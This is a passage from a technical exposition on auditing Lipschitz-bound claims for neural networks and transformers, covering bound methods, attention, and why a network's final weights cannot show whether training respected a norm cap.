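The product bound is rarely loose for a single layer. Kuang and colleagues prove that for almost every square weight matrix, whatever the biases, some input puts every neuron at the steepest point of its activation at once. The layer's Lipschitz constant is then the norm of the matrix times the activation's steepest slope. Biases begin to affect the constant when a second weight matrix combines the neurons' outputs.

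Consider the function

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x + b).

The first neuron is active when x is above 0, and the second when x is below b. Each contributes a slope of 1 where it is active. With b = −1, they are never active together, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. With b = 1, both are active between 0 and 1, and the constant is 2. Both networks have the same weights, so a method that uses only the weights must return the same bound for both, and that bound must be at least 2 to be valid for the second. The product bound, SeqLip and LipSDP therefore cannot confirm a developer's true claim that the first network has a bound of 1.

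The gap can be much larger. Kuang and colleagues add up the outputs of d neurons, ReLU(x + bᵢ), with alternating signs. If the biases are 1, 2, 3, …, d, the neurons switch on one at a time as x increases, and each cancels the slope of the one before, so the total slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, all the subtracted neurons are active between −1 and 1 while the others are off. With 100 neurons, the Lipschitz constant is then 50. The product bound is 100 for both sets of biases, and any method that ignores biases must return at least 50 for both.

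The problem can also arise without cancelling signs. For 100 tanh neurons with all weights equal to 1, the constant is 100 if the biases are all zero, because every neuron is steepest at the same point. With biases of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the steep parts lie side by side and the constant is about 2. In deeper networks, the overestimates from ignoring biases multiply. For four of the 100-neuron ReLU units in sequence, each with a true constant of 1, a method that ignores biases must return at least 50⁴, or 6.25 million.

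The auditor can recover some of this by using the biases within a region. For b = −1 and inputs from −2 to 2, bound propagation first gives a bound of 2, because either neuron might be active. Splitting the region at −0.5 certifies a bound of 1, since the first neuron is always off on the left and the second is always off on the right. As with dead neurons, this works well only when a few splits are enough.

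### Rescaling a neuron

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. For f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), multiplying the first neuron by 100 gives

f(x) = 0.01 · ReLU(100x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The first weight matrix is now (100, 1), with a norm of just over 100, and the second is (0.01, −1), with a norm of just over 1, so the product bound has risen from 2 to about 100. Kuang and colleagues prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound.

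They note that LipSDP with one multiplier per layer has the same weakness, while the version with one multiplier per neuron does not. The reason is visible in the example. The original proof that f has a bound of 1 uses a multiplier of 1 for each neuron. After the rescaling, the first neuron's input and output changes are both 100 times larger, so their product is 10,000 times larger. Reducing its multiplier to 1/10,000 restores exactly the same inequality. A single multiplier for the whole layer can't make this correction. Working out each bound for the two versions of f gives:

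| Bound | Original f | One neuron multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 1 | 1 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 1 | 50 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 70.7 |
| Product bound | 2 | 100 |

Bound propagation also gives the same bound after rescaling, apart from rounding, because a positive factor doesn't change whether a neuron is active, and the factor cancels when the method multiplies the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Measured lower bounds don't change either, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

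The auditor can also use rescaling to lower the product bound. Every rescaled version computes the same function, so the product bound of each is a valid U, and the auditor can search for the smallest. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, the smallest value is the sum over hidden neurons of the absolute value of the incoming weight times the outgoing weight. For f, this is 1 + 1 = 2. Rescaling can therefore undo the increase to 100, but it can't lower the bound to the true constant of 1, because the sum doesn't account for cancellation between the two neurons.

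A developer can also keep the product bound close to the true constant during training. When Kuang and colleagues penalised the product bound while training MNIST classifiers, it averaged 5.69 at the end of training, about 10% above the measured lower bound of 5.18. For such a network, an auditor could accept a declared bound of 6 and reject one of 5.

### Rewriting a network to meet or break a cap

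Rescaling a neuron can change the layer norms without changing the function, so the weight claim can be true of one version of a network and false of another. Suppose a developer declares a cap of 1.5 on each matrix's norm. The original f satisfies the cap, with two norms of 1.41. The version with a neuron multiplied by 100 violates it, although the two networks' outputs differ at most by rounding error.

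A developer can also rescale a network that breaks a cap so that its weights comply. If the cap is 2 and a ReLU network has two matrices with norms of 6 and 0.5, the developer can divide the first matrix and its bias by 3 and multiply the second matrix by 3. The norms become 2 and 1.5, so the weight claim is true of the finished weights, even though training produced a matrix whose norm was three times the cap.

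This rewriting can't make a false function claim pass, because every version's product bound is at least the true Lipschitz constant. If some of a network's layer norms exceed their caps but the caps multiply to L or less, the auditor should look for a rescaling that brings every norm under its cap, since finding one would prove the function claim.

The versions aren't interchangeable for every purpose. Adding the same amount of noise to every weight, or storing all of a layer's weights with the same spacing between values, affects a weight of 0.01 much more than a weight of 1. A developer who makes a weight claim because of noise or rounding needs to make it about the exact weights the deployed network uses.

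### How far trained networks are from the worst case

A natural reply to the hardness results and constructed examples is that trained networks are rarely worst cases. Fazlyab and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that LipSDP's bounds for MNIST networks almost coincide with the true constant. But Fazlyab and colleagues judged this by the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which isn't always a valid lower bound for ReLU networks. They also obtained the closest agreement with the variant that uses pair multipliers, which can certify false bounds. Comparisons between upper bounds and values measured by running the network are more reliable, and they vary enormously:

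| Trained network | Upper bound | Measured lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, MNIST | 13.6 (GLipSDP) | 13.3 | 1.02 |
| One hidden layer, Iris flower data | 179.2 (product bound) | 105.7 | 1.7 |
| MNIST classifier of Kuang and colleagues, trained without the penalty | 187.3 (product bound) | 59.0 | 3.2 |
| 4-layer convolutional network, MNIST | 174 (AutoLip) | 25.5 | 6.8 |
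| 8-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 787 (LipLT) | 31 | 25 |
| 10-layer convolutional network, MNIST | 4.5 million (AutoLip) | 107.8 | 42,000 |

For the residual network, an auditor could confirm or refute almost any declared bound, because only those between 13.3 and 13.6 would stay undecided. For the ten-layer convolutional network, any declared bound between about 108 and 4.5 million would stay undecided.

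A large ratio can mean that the bound is too high or that the measured value is too low. Scaman and Virmaux think that their measured values for the convolutional networks are probably too low. They got these values from simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse points less and less often as it runs. On their ten-layer network with two inputs, annealing found a slope of 5.77, about a third of the 17.1 found by the grid search. If annealing underestimated the slope of the ten-layer convolutional network by the same factor, the ratio would still be about 14,000.

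The two-input network also shows that ordinary training can produce networks whose true constant is far below the faster bounds. Even SeqLip's bound was 144 times the value found by grid search. This network isn't hard in the sense of the NP-hardness results, since a grid search is enough to measure its constant. If the bounds were similarly loose for a network with 3,072 inputs, the auditor could not use a grid search instead.

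Exact methods do better on trained networks than in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis introduced LipMIP, an exact method based on mixed-integer programming. They note that solvers for such programs usually take far less than the exponential worst-case time, but they don't expect LipMIP to handle the largest image classifiers.

The proof that LipMIP is exact requires the boundaries where neurons switch on to be in general position, meaning roughly that they don't coincide or overlap in unusual ways. Almost all possible weights satisfy this condition, but pruning or rounding the weights can produce exact coincidences. For example, if both biases of f are zero, the two neurons cancel everywhere and the Lipschitz constant is 0. But at x = 0, LipMIP's rules let each neuron count as on or off independently, so the program returns 1. This is still a valid upper bound, but it doesn't show whether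 a declared bound of 0.5 holds, even though the solver has finished.

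## Transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and a small ordinary network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The final layer computes a logit for every token that could come next. The methods described so far can bound the Lipschitz constants of the MLPs, but attention needs a different method because it multiplies its inputs by each other.

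### Why attention has no global bound

For each token, attention outputs a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, multiplied by a trained value matrix. The weights are the softmax of a list of scores. Each score is the dot product of two tokens' vectors, after a trained query matrix has transformed one and a trained key matrix has transformed the other.

Take three tokens that are single numbers, t, R and −R, and set all the trained weights to 1. The output for the first token is

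(R·e^(tR) − R·e^(−tR) + t·e^(t²)) / (e^(tR) + e^(−tR) + e^(t²)).

At t = 0, all three scores are 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. The slope there is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 100, moving t from 0 to 0.1 shifts nearly all the weight to the second token, and the output jumps from 0 to almost 100. Since R can be as large as we like, the slope has no upper limit.

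Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The result holds for sequences and vectors of any size and for every p-norm, provided that the trained matrices aren't zero. When one token's vector is zero, the slope grows with the variance of the others, even if the queries and keys have biases. A global function claim about an attention layer on its own is therefore false for every L. An auditor can refute it by setting one token's vector to zero and spreading the others far enough apart.

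Kim and colleagues also propose a replacement, L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between them. In the example, a token at 0 would give a token at 10 a relative weight of e^(−100), so distant tokens no longer have much effect on the output. L2 attention has a finite global Lipschitz bound if the queries and keys share one matrix, though in Euclidean norm the bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

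They compared the designs on predicting the next character of text, using a fixed learning rate. Standard attention reached its best test loss, 1.017, with eight layers and failed to train with more than ten. L2 attention reached 1.008 with twelve layers. A version that divides each attention block by its bound needed 16 layers to reach 1.029.

### Bounded inputs and normalisation

Standard attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a bounded set. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give an explicit bound for n tokens whose vectors have length at most R. For masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the bound is

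√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n).

V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices, including the usual scaling of the scores. The bound uses the Euclidean norm over all tokens' vectors together. It grows like √n because many tokens can attend to the same one. If all n tokens put all their attention weight on one token, moving that token by 1 moves each of the n outputs by up to ‖V‖, for a combined Euclidean change of up to √n · ‖V‖. This source of growth disappears if the distance between two sequences is instead the largest change in any single token.

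In most transformers, normalisation keeps the vectors bounded. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by √(variance + ε), and applies a trained scale and shift. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the trained scale is 1 and the shift is 0, a normalised vector with 768 entries has length at most √768, or about 27.7. For 100 tokens, with ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, the masked bound is then about 13,400.

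Normalisation also has a Lipschitz constant. When a vector's entries are almost equal, their variance is close to 0, so layer normalisation multiplies small differences by nearly 1/√ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, this factor is about 316. For RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, *ROAD* (2026) gives a corresponding bound of the largest trained scale divided by √ε. If ε is 0, neither version has a finite Lipschitz constant.

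Many current models normalise the input to each block, then add the block's output to the unnormalised input. Attention alone has no global Lipschitz bound, but normalisation followed by attention has one when the number of tokens is fixed. The original transformer normalised after each block instead, so its first attention layer receives unnormalised embeddings and has no global bound on continuous inputs.

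The finite bound is usually far too large to be useful. In the example, normalisation and attention together have a bound of 13,400 × 316, or about 4.2 million. Twelve such blocks give more than 10⁷⁹, before counting the MLPs. Part of this bound comes from nearly constant vectors, which may never occur. If the auditor could prove that the standard deviation before each normalisation is at least 1 on the declared domain, the factor of 316 would fall to about 1. The bound would still be about 10⁴⁹.

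Castin and colleagues also measured the Jacobian norms of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, using passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. For 100 tokens, the Jacobian of one layer has about 5.9 billion entries, so they found its norm by power iteration without building the matrix. In most cases the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, which is slower than the worst case. In pretrained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the size of the normalised vectors varied with text length.

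Gradient ascent was poor at finding steeper inputs, but Castin and colleagues produced the √n growth that the theory allows by constructing inputs from the eigenvectors of A. An auditor with the weights can do the same, but these inputs go directly into one attention layer, and there may be no text that produces them. They can therefore refute a claim about that layer, but not necessarily one about the whole model.

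### What a small change to a text is

Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so a Lipschitz bound for a language model applies to their embeddings. The developer has to say whether the domain includes all vectors of the right size or only the embeddings of actual tokens. A domain of only token embeddings is finite for texts of limited length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that this makes the inputs bounded, so the lack of a global bound matters little in practice. The larger domain matters if users can supply vectors directly, as in prompt tuning, which puts trained vectors that needn't match any token in front of the text.

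Replacing one token with another can change a model's input a lot. If every embedding has a root-mean-square size of at most 1, two embeddings can differ by up to 2. A model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 could then change its logits by up to 20 in root-mean-square size when one token changes. With 50,000 possible tokens, that would allow a single logit to change by almost 4,500 if the others stayed the same. A small bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's answer stays the same when the wording changes. Often the answer should change, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

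Inserting a word makes the two texts different lengths, so their embeddings can no longer be subtracted position by position. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats each text as a cloud of vectors and measures how far one cloud has to move to become the other. This distance can compare texts of any length, but a Lipschitz bound measured with it is a different claim from one measured by subtracting embeddings.

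### A transformer built to have a bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with a bound enforced at every step, which required several changes to the architecture:

- They removed layer normalisation, the separate normalisation of queries and keys, and a function that limited the size of the logits.
- A standard residual connection computes x + block(x), which can double the bound at every block even if the block's own bound is 1. They used (1 − α)·x + α·block(x), where α is 1 divided by the number of blocks.
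- They divided the attention scores by d, the length of the query vectors, where standard attention divides by √d. They also divided the output of attention by 3, because one input affects it in three ways, through the queries, keys and values.
- They replaced the squared ReLU in the MLPs, whose slope has no limit, with GELU divided by 1.1289, whose slope never exceeds 1.
- After every training step, they capped each weight matrix and limited each embedding to a root-mean-square size of 1.

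Without normalisation, nothing resets the size of the vectors between layers, and the bound on attention depends on that size, so the calculation has two steps. It uses root-mean-square norms and defines the distance between two sequences as the largest change in any token.

The first step finds a limit, a, on the size of any token's vector at each point in the network. This limit is 1 for the embeddings. An MLP whose two matrices have norms w₁ and w₂ outputs a vector of size at most w₁w₂a/1.1289. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors, which is never larger than the largest of them, so its limit is the product of a and the norms of the value and output matrices, divided by 3. The residual connection then adds the limits for its two branches, weighted by 1 − α and α.

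The second step carries the Lipschitz bound through the same blocks. If a block has bound B, the residual connection multiplies the bound so far by (1 − α) + αB. For an MLP, B is w₁w₂. For attention, it is

B = (1/3) · w_O · (w_Q + w_K + w_V) · max(1, w_V · max(w_Q, w_K) · a²),

where w_Q, w_K, w_V and w_O are the norms of the query, key, value and output matrices. If every norm is 1, a never exceeds 1 and each B is 1, so the bound doesn't grow however many blocks there are.

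Newhouse and colleagues also divide the MLP's Lipschitz bound by 1.1289 in the second step. This counts the same reduction twice, because dividing GELU by 1.1289 has already brought its steepest slope down to 1. For a network with 12 MLPs and all norms equal to 1, the computed bound is about 6% too low, so a bound of 10 should be about 10.6. For larger norms, the bound is too low by at most a factor of 4.3. An auditor should therefore redo the calculation even when the developer supplies one.

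### What the bound cost in accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues first trained transformers with about two million parameters to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. One with three layers and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, better than the 1.47 of the published baseline, which they acknowledge may not have been well tuned. Another, with a bound of 6.02, reached 1.20.

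The larger test used a 12-layer model with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text. It started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a fixed validation loss in the shortest time. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, and the largest activation is the largest number seen inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
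|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 predicted little more than half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The new architecture failed to train without any caps, so the caps were necessary even where the bound was enormous.

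The bound grows so quickly because the limit for attention contains a². With every norm at 16, a grows by a factor of about 47 per layer and reaches 10²⁰ after twelve layers. The last attention block alone then multiplies the Lipschitz bound by about 10⁴⁰. The largest observed activation was 160, far below the worst case that the calculation allows.

Small violations of a cap also increase the bound greatly. Spectral normalisation used only two rounds of power iteration per step, and the norms ended up about 10% above their caps. Raising every norm from 8 to 8.8 in the formulas multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁶, which could explain much of the difference between the two models with a cap of 8.

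LipsFormer, an earlier Lipschitz design for image transformers, constrains the architecture but not the weights during training. Newhouse and colleagues adapted it to the same task, where it reached 30.1% accuracy, and calculated a Lipschitz bound of about 10¹³⁰. They set ε to 10⁻⁶ in its attention layers because the official code's value of 0 may rule out any finite bound.

*ROAD* also scales the residual connections in a transformer that is part of an image system. Its Lipschitz bound is guaranteed to stay below a constant that doesn't depend on depth, but only for the weights at the start of training, not for the final weights that an auditor has.

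### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is worth

An auditor can check a declared bound of 10²⁶⁴ by computing the matrix norms and following the two steps. If the result is no larger than the declared bound, the function claim is true. But two embeddings can be up to 2 apart, so the bound allows the logits to change by up to 2 × 10²⁶⁴ when one word changes, far more than the largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

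No measurement could refute a claim that a network satisfies a bound this large. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest possible difference between two finite outputs, divided by the smallest nonzero difference between two inputs with 768 entries, is about 10⁸⁵. This is far below the bound, so any network of this shape would pass the test, whatever its weights. The bound is also no help with robustness, because even when one logit leads by 5, it guarantees the same answer only for input changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶⁴.

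Better constants for individual operations won't close a gap of this size. Nair lowers the bound for softmax from 1 to 1/2, which removes a factor of 2 from the largest terms in LipsFormer's attention bound. Over twelve attention layers, this reduces the bound by at most a factor of 4,096, against a total of 10¹³⁰. The constant of 1/2 cannot be improved further, and Nair's experiments on transformers, including the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, also support this value.

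### Sensitivity measured on a language model

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, measured how sensitive the loss of the open-weight model LLaMA-2-7B is to its input embeddings. Because the loss is a single number, they needed only its gradient rather than a Jacobian with a row for every logit. On one text, the gradient norm was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens, but a few were much larger. They mainly tracked the average norm, which is easier to compare between models but gives a weaker lower bound on the loss's Lipschitz constant than the largest norm.

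They then stored the weights with fewer bits. At 3 bits, the gradients rose noticeably although the model's predictions had barely deteriorated, and with fewer bits the gradients rose further. As with certificates, the auditor therefore needs to test the quantised version if that is what users run.

These gradients reveal little about a declared bound on the logits because the loss, like the softmax probabilities, is almost flat when the model is confident and correct. To check such a bound, the auditor would need to differentiate the logits themselves, or at least the difference between two of them.

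### Checking the caps matrix by matrix

The weight claim remains easy to check in a large model, because the auditor can examine each matrix separately without running the network. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each, or 224 in total. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, the spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that the auditor can compute in about 4 × 10¹¹ operations.

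All 224 matrices together take a little under 10¹⁴ operations, or less than two minutes on hardware that performs 10¹² per second. Training the model took nearly 10²³ operations, about a billion times as many. The number of operations grows with the number of matrices and roughly with the cube of their width, so a much larger model may take hours, but that is still a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it.

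The auditor has to measure the matrices in the same norm the developer used. For a matrix that turns 768 numbers into 3,072, a root-mean-square norm of 16 corresponds to a spectral norm of 32. The auditor also needs to know how the file stores the matrices, because many programs join the query, key and value matrices into one. If each of the three has a spectral norm of 1, the joined matrix can have a spectral norm of up to √3, about 1.73, so it can appear to break a cap that all three satisfy.

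A strict check would probably reject a cap of exactly 1 for the transformer with a declared bound of 10, because of the 10% overshoot. The developer could declare a cap that allows for the overshoot, or compute the norms accurately after training and shrink any matrix that exceeds its cap. Shrinking the matrices would make the weight claim true, but not the history claim.

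## Why final weights do not fix the training history

If a developer shrinks every weight matrix to fit under its norm cap after training, an auditor can compute the norms and confirm that the final weights meet the caps. But the auditor can't confirm that the weights met the caps at every earlier step, because the finished network doesn't contain those earlier weights. Two training runs can end at exactly the same weights even if only one stayed under the caps throughout.

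A network with one weight shows how two training histories can end at the same weights. Suppose f(x) = wx is trained to output 0.75 for the input 1, and the bound requires the absolute value of w to stay at or below 1. With the loss (w − 0.75)²/2 and a learning rate of 1/2, each step of gradient descent moves w halfway towards 0.75. A run that starts at 0 goes through 0.375, 0.563 and 0.656 and never exceeds the bound. A run that starts at 3 goes through 1.875, 1.313 and 1.031, and only drops below 1 at the fourth step. In 32-bit arithmetic, both runs reach exactly 0.75 within 26 steps. The auditor therefore receives the same weight from both runs, although only the first stayed within the bound throughout training.

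### The argument by premises

The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The auditor's verdict depends only on the final network.
2. Every set of weights that meets the constraint can be the end of a run that enforced it, and also the end of a run that did not.
3. Therefore, no test on the weights accepts the result of every constrained run and rejects the result of every other run.

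The conclusion also covers tests that use random inputs. Suppose a test accepts a particular network with probability p. The test is wrong with probability 1 − p if the network came from a constrained run, and with probability p if it came from an unconstrained run. These probabilities add up to 1 for every test, so at least one of them is 50% or more. More computation might settle the function claim for an undecided auditor, but it can't show whether the run was constrained, because the auditor has identical data in both cases.

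The first premise holds because the auditor has only the weights, the architecture, the declared bound and the network's response to any input, and these are the same after both runs. Training records could differ between the runs, but the auditor does not have them.

The second premise needs more support. For the constrained half, a developer can start a run at the weights in question, enforce the cap and leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) routinely starts from finished weights. If a developer takes a network from an unconstrained run, shrinks its matrices to meet the cap and fine-tunes it under the cap, the constraint holds at every step of the fine-tuning. Whether the claim about training history is true then depends on where training began, so the developer has to specify that too.

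Any weights that meet the cap could also have come from unconstrained training followed by a single projection. Multiplying one of the matrices by a large enough number breaks the cap. An unconstrained run that reaches the enlarged matrix can return to the original weights by dividing that matrix by the same number. Ordinary training often produces such enlarged matrices, because larger logits make a classifier's probabilities more extreme.

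The developer can also turn on the constraint late in training. Suppose a matrix has a spectral norm of 50 after a long run with AdamW, and the developer switches to Muon with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, which caps the norm at 10. Each step removes at least 0.2% of any excess over the cap, so after 10,000 steps the excess has fallen from 40 to at most 0.00000008. If those steps are the last tenth of training, the matrix was over the cap for most of the first nine tenths, but its final norm is indistinguishable from that of a matrix whose norm never exceeded 10.

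### Runs that cross the bound

Kuang and colleagues use a penalty method that routinely lets the network exceed its target bound during training. They trained MNIST classifiers with ten target bounds between 10 and 100, running each for 200,000 steps and adjusting the penalty every 200 steps. The penalty starts very weak, at 0.0001, and can grow only while the network is over the target. If the product bound stays 20% too high, each adjustment multiplies the penalty by 1.2, so a tenfold increase takes 13 adjustments, or 2,600 steps.

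This method produced 20 classifiers, some using ReLU activations and others using sine and cosine. Nineteen finished within their targets. An auditor who received one of these nineteen would compute the product bound, accept the function claim and find no sign in the norms that earlier versions had exceeded the target.

For these classifiers, Kuang and colleagues report training losses averaged over only the steps at which the network met its bound. All ten of their autoencoders met the bound at the final step, so the researchers never had to use an earlier version. An earlier version that met the bound would also have satisfied a claim about the network's function, but not the claim about its training history.

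Kuang and colleagues compared their classifiers with four designs that satisfy the bound at every step by construction. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and every target, so an auditor couldn't have used it to tell which runs had crossed the bound.

### A constrained form that fits every compliant network

The developer might instead supply the parameters of a built-in constraint, such as the free matrix in a Cayley transform. If the optimiser adjusted only those parameters, the constraint held at every step, but the parameters don't show that the optimiser ever used them.

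Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, introduced sandwich layers, which turn freely chosen numbers into weights that always satisfy the LipSDP condition. For a single linear layer with a bound of 1, the construction is W = 2AᵀB, where a Cayley transform guarantees that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. With only one weight, A and B can be written as cos θ and sin θ, which gives

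w = 2 · cos θ · sin θ = sin 2θ.

The weight w = sin 2θ is between −1 and 1 for every θ, so an optimiser that adjusts θ can never break a cap of 1. Every number between −1 and 1 also equals sin 2θ for some θ, so the developer whose run started at w = 3 and ended at 0.75 can calculate afterwards that θ is about 0.424. Supplying θ instead of w would make the run look constrained from the start.

Wang and Manchester prove the same equivalence for whole feedforward networks. A network satisfies the LipSDP condition for a given bound if and only if its weights can be written in their form. To convert an existing network, a developer could find the multipliers with LipSDP, factor the LipSDP matrix and work back from the factors to the free parameters. The equivalence helps in training because the optimiser can reach every network that LipSDP could certify. An auditor can use the form to support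 the claim about the network's function, but not as evidence of how the network was trained.

Other constrained forms are narrower. SDP-based Lipschitz Layers, one of the four designs Kuang and colleagues compare, are residual layers with a built-in bound. Wang and Manchester describe a simple residual layer with a bound of 1.001 that satisfies the corresponding semidefinite condition, but no choice of parameters in that design can produce it. If a network fits a form that ordinary networks almost never fit, someone probably put it into that form on purpose, but they may have done so after training. For example, setting all the singular values of any square matrix to 1 makes it orthogonal in one operation.

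### The same problem in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing a training example's influence from a finished network, for instance because a user has withdrawn consent. The most direct method is to retrain the network without the example. Other methods save computation by adjusting the finished weights, and their developers often count them as successful if the result is close to what retraining would have produced. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, object that a developer could pass this test without changing the network, because training without the example might have led to the original weights.

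Training computes each update from the average gradient of a small batch of examples, so different batches can produce the same update. Suppose a batch contains two examples whose gradients for some weight are 1 and 3, and a user wants the second one removed. Two other examples with gradients of 0 and 4 have the same average, so they would have changed that weight by the same amount. If the developer can find such a replacement for every batch that contains the unwanted example, they can construct an alternative history that never used it and still leads to the same weights, up to a small error at each step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and report that it is possible for standard models and datasets. They conclude that an auditor checking a claim of unlearning can verify only that the developer used a particular algorithm designed to allow outside scrutiny.

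A claim that a network was trained under a Lipschitz constraint has the same basic problem as an unlearning claim, but it would be easier to settle with more evidence. In unlearning, even a complete and genuine list of the intermediate weights doesn't show which examples the developer used, because different batches can produce the same steps. Such a list would be enough to verify a cap on spectral norms. The auditor could compute the norms of every version without knowing anything about the data.

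### When the final weights refute the history claim

A developer whose final weights break the constraint cannot use this argument to defend the history claim. The last update produced those weights, so the claim is false unless someone changed them afterwards. For example, the twentieth classifier of Kuang and colleagues had a target of 77.43 but finished with a product bound of 77.60. The transformers that Newhouse and colleagues trained with spectral normalisation also finished with norms about 10% over their caps.

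Changes after training complicate the refutation because they can break a cap that training respected. Fine-tuning changes every matrix. If a matrix has norm 1 and the change has norm 0.2, the new norm can be as high as 1.2. Quantisation usually has a smaller effect. For the 512 × 512 matrix discussed earlier, rounding to 8 bits would typically add no more than about 0.01 to the norm, so a stored norm of 1.01 is compatible with a cap of 1 during training. Rescaling a neuron can also push a matrix over its cap without changing the function the network computes.

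Merging combines the weights of several networks, and some methods can break a cap on the norms of individual matrices. Averaging can't, because the average of two matrices with norm at most 1 also has norm at most 1. Another method, which can break the cap, adds the changes from two fine-tuned versions to their common ancestor. If a weight is 0.5 in the ancestor and 0.9 in both versions, the merged weight is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3.

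However, averaging can break a constraint on the whole network. Wang and Manchester point out that the set of weights satisfying a given Lipschitz bound is not convex, so the average of two networks in the set can violate the bound. For example, a two-layer linear network with weights 2 and 0.5 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does one with weights 0.5 and 2. Averaging them gives a network with both weights equal to 1.25 and a Lipschitz constant of about 1.56.

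Averaging can also hide a violation. Some developers release a running average of the weights from recent steps because it often gives a more accurate network than the weights from the last step. If a weight alternates between 1.2 and 0.7, its average is 0.95, which meets a cap of 1 even though the weight exceeded the cap at half of the steps.

To refute the history claim, the auditor therefore has to know that the last update produced the weights. The function and weight claims don't require this.

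### Marks that a constraint leaves

The argument rules out a perfect test, but an auditor might accept a good guess. Most developers don't start from finished weights or construct misleading training histories, and training under a Lipschitz bound may produce recognisable patterns in a network.

Small norms are the clearest sign that a network's weights did not come from ordinary training alone. Khromov and Singh found that the product bound grew throughout training in networks trained without a constraint. In a network with 256 hidden neurons, the product bound grew by a factor of 66 and the measured lower bound by a factor of 63. With 65,536 hidden neurons, the product bound grew by a factor of 10 and the lower bound by a factor of 40. One possible reason is that larger logits can keep lowering the usual classification loss, although the growth also occurred with squared error. In ResNet-50,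 the product bound was about 10²⁷ before training began. A network of that depth with a product bound of 10 is almost certainly not the result of ordinary training alone.

Training without a Lipschitz constraint can leave a much weaker mark on the weights of small networks. Kuang and colleagues trained a three-layer MNIST classifier this way to 97% accuracy, and its product bound was only 26.8. If a developer had declared a bound of 30, an auditor could have immediately confirmed that the network satisfied it, even though no constraint was used in training.

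The singular values may reveal more than the norm does. For example, a matrix might have singular values 3, 2, 1.4 and 0.6, with a cap of 1. The table shows how applying each of four methods that Newhouse and colleagues compare would change this matrix, if each were applied once and computed exactly.

| Method | Singular values afterwards | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.67, 0.47, 0.2 | The largest value is exactly at the cap |
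| Hard cap | 1, 1, 1, 0.6 | Several values are at the cap |
| Orthogonalisation | 1, 1, 1, 1 | All values are at the cap |
| Spectral hammer | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.6 | One value is at the cap, but others may be above it |

The soft cap works in small steps, so large singular values should collect just below the limit. Newhouse and colleagues note that it can shrink the norm slightly too much late in training, when the learning rate falls. Muon with weight decay keeps every singular value below 1/λ but does not move them to that limit. Wang and Manchester cite experiments in which Almost-Orthogonal Layers end up nearly orthogonal after training, even though their formula only requires a spectral norm of at most 1.

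A network trained under a constraint may still lack these marks. Newhouse and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with three matrices, each capped at 3. The caps allow a product of 27, but the product bound was only 15.2, so at least one matrix must have finished well below its cap.

Checking the matrices separately can also mislead. Wang and Manchester fitted a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1, using sandwich layers with a built-in bound of 1. The product of the layers' spectral norms still reached 65.9, because LipSDP accounts for how neighbouring layers interact. An auditor who looked for a cap on each norm would have missed a constraint that held at every training step.

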